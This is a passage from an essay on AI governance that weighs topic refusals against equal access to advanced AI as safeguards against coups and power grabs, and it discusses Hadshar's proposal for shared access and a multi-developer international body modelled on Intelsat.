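Refusing certain topics is most useful against the technology route, because the AI can withhold knowledge that few people have, such as designs for new weapons. It works less well for political advice. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that any piece of information can be relevant to any topic, depending on what one already knows. He was writing about what an AI might infer from limited data, but the same is true of users. Someone who asks about an army's fuel orders might be preparing a budget or planning a coup. A government trying to prevent a coup needs to know which officers plotters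 would approach, and so do the plotters. Refusals would also do little about the route through lawful office, since campaigning and appointing commanders are legal.

Equal access to the AI would reduce the gap between one user and everybody else. Rivals would regain some hope of winning later elections, and so have a reason to wait for them, but the AI would help plotters too.

Hadshar's proposal avoids part of this problem. She would make sure that the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists have access to the most advanced AI alongside the executive. None of these three normally commands troops, so better advice would mainly help them notice and publicise abuses. For international governance, she prefers a body that hires several competing developers to one that puts all AI development in a single institution. Her model is Intelsat, which many countries set up in the 1960s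 to run communications satellites.

Equal access conflicts with refusals when the questions are about weapons, because giving every party the same dangerous designs would make everyone less safe. The simplest compromise would be to refuse weapons questions from all parties and answer their other questions.
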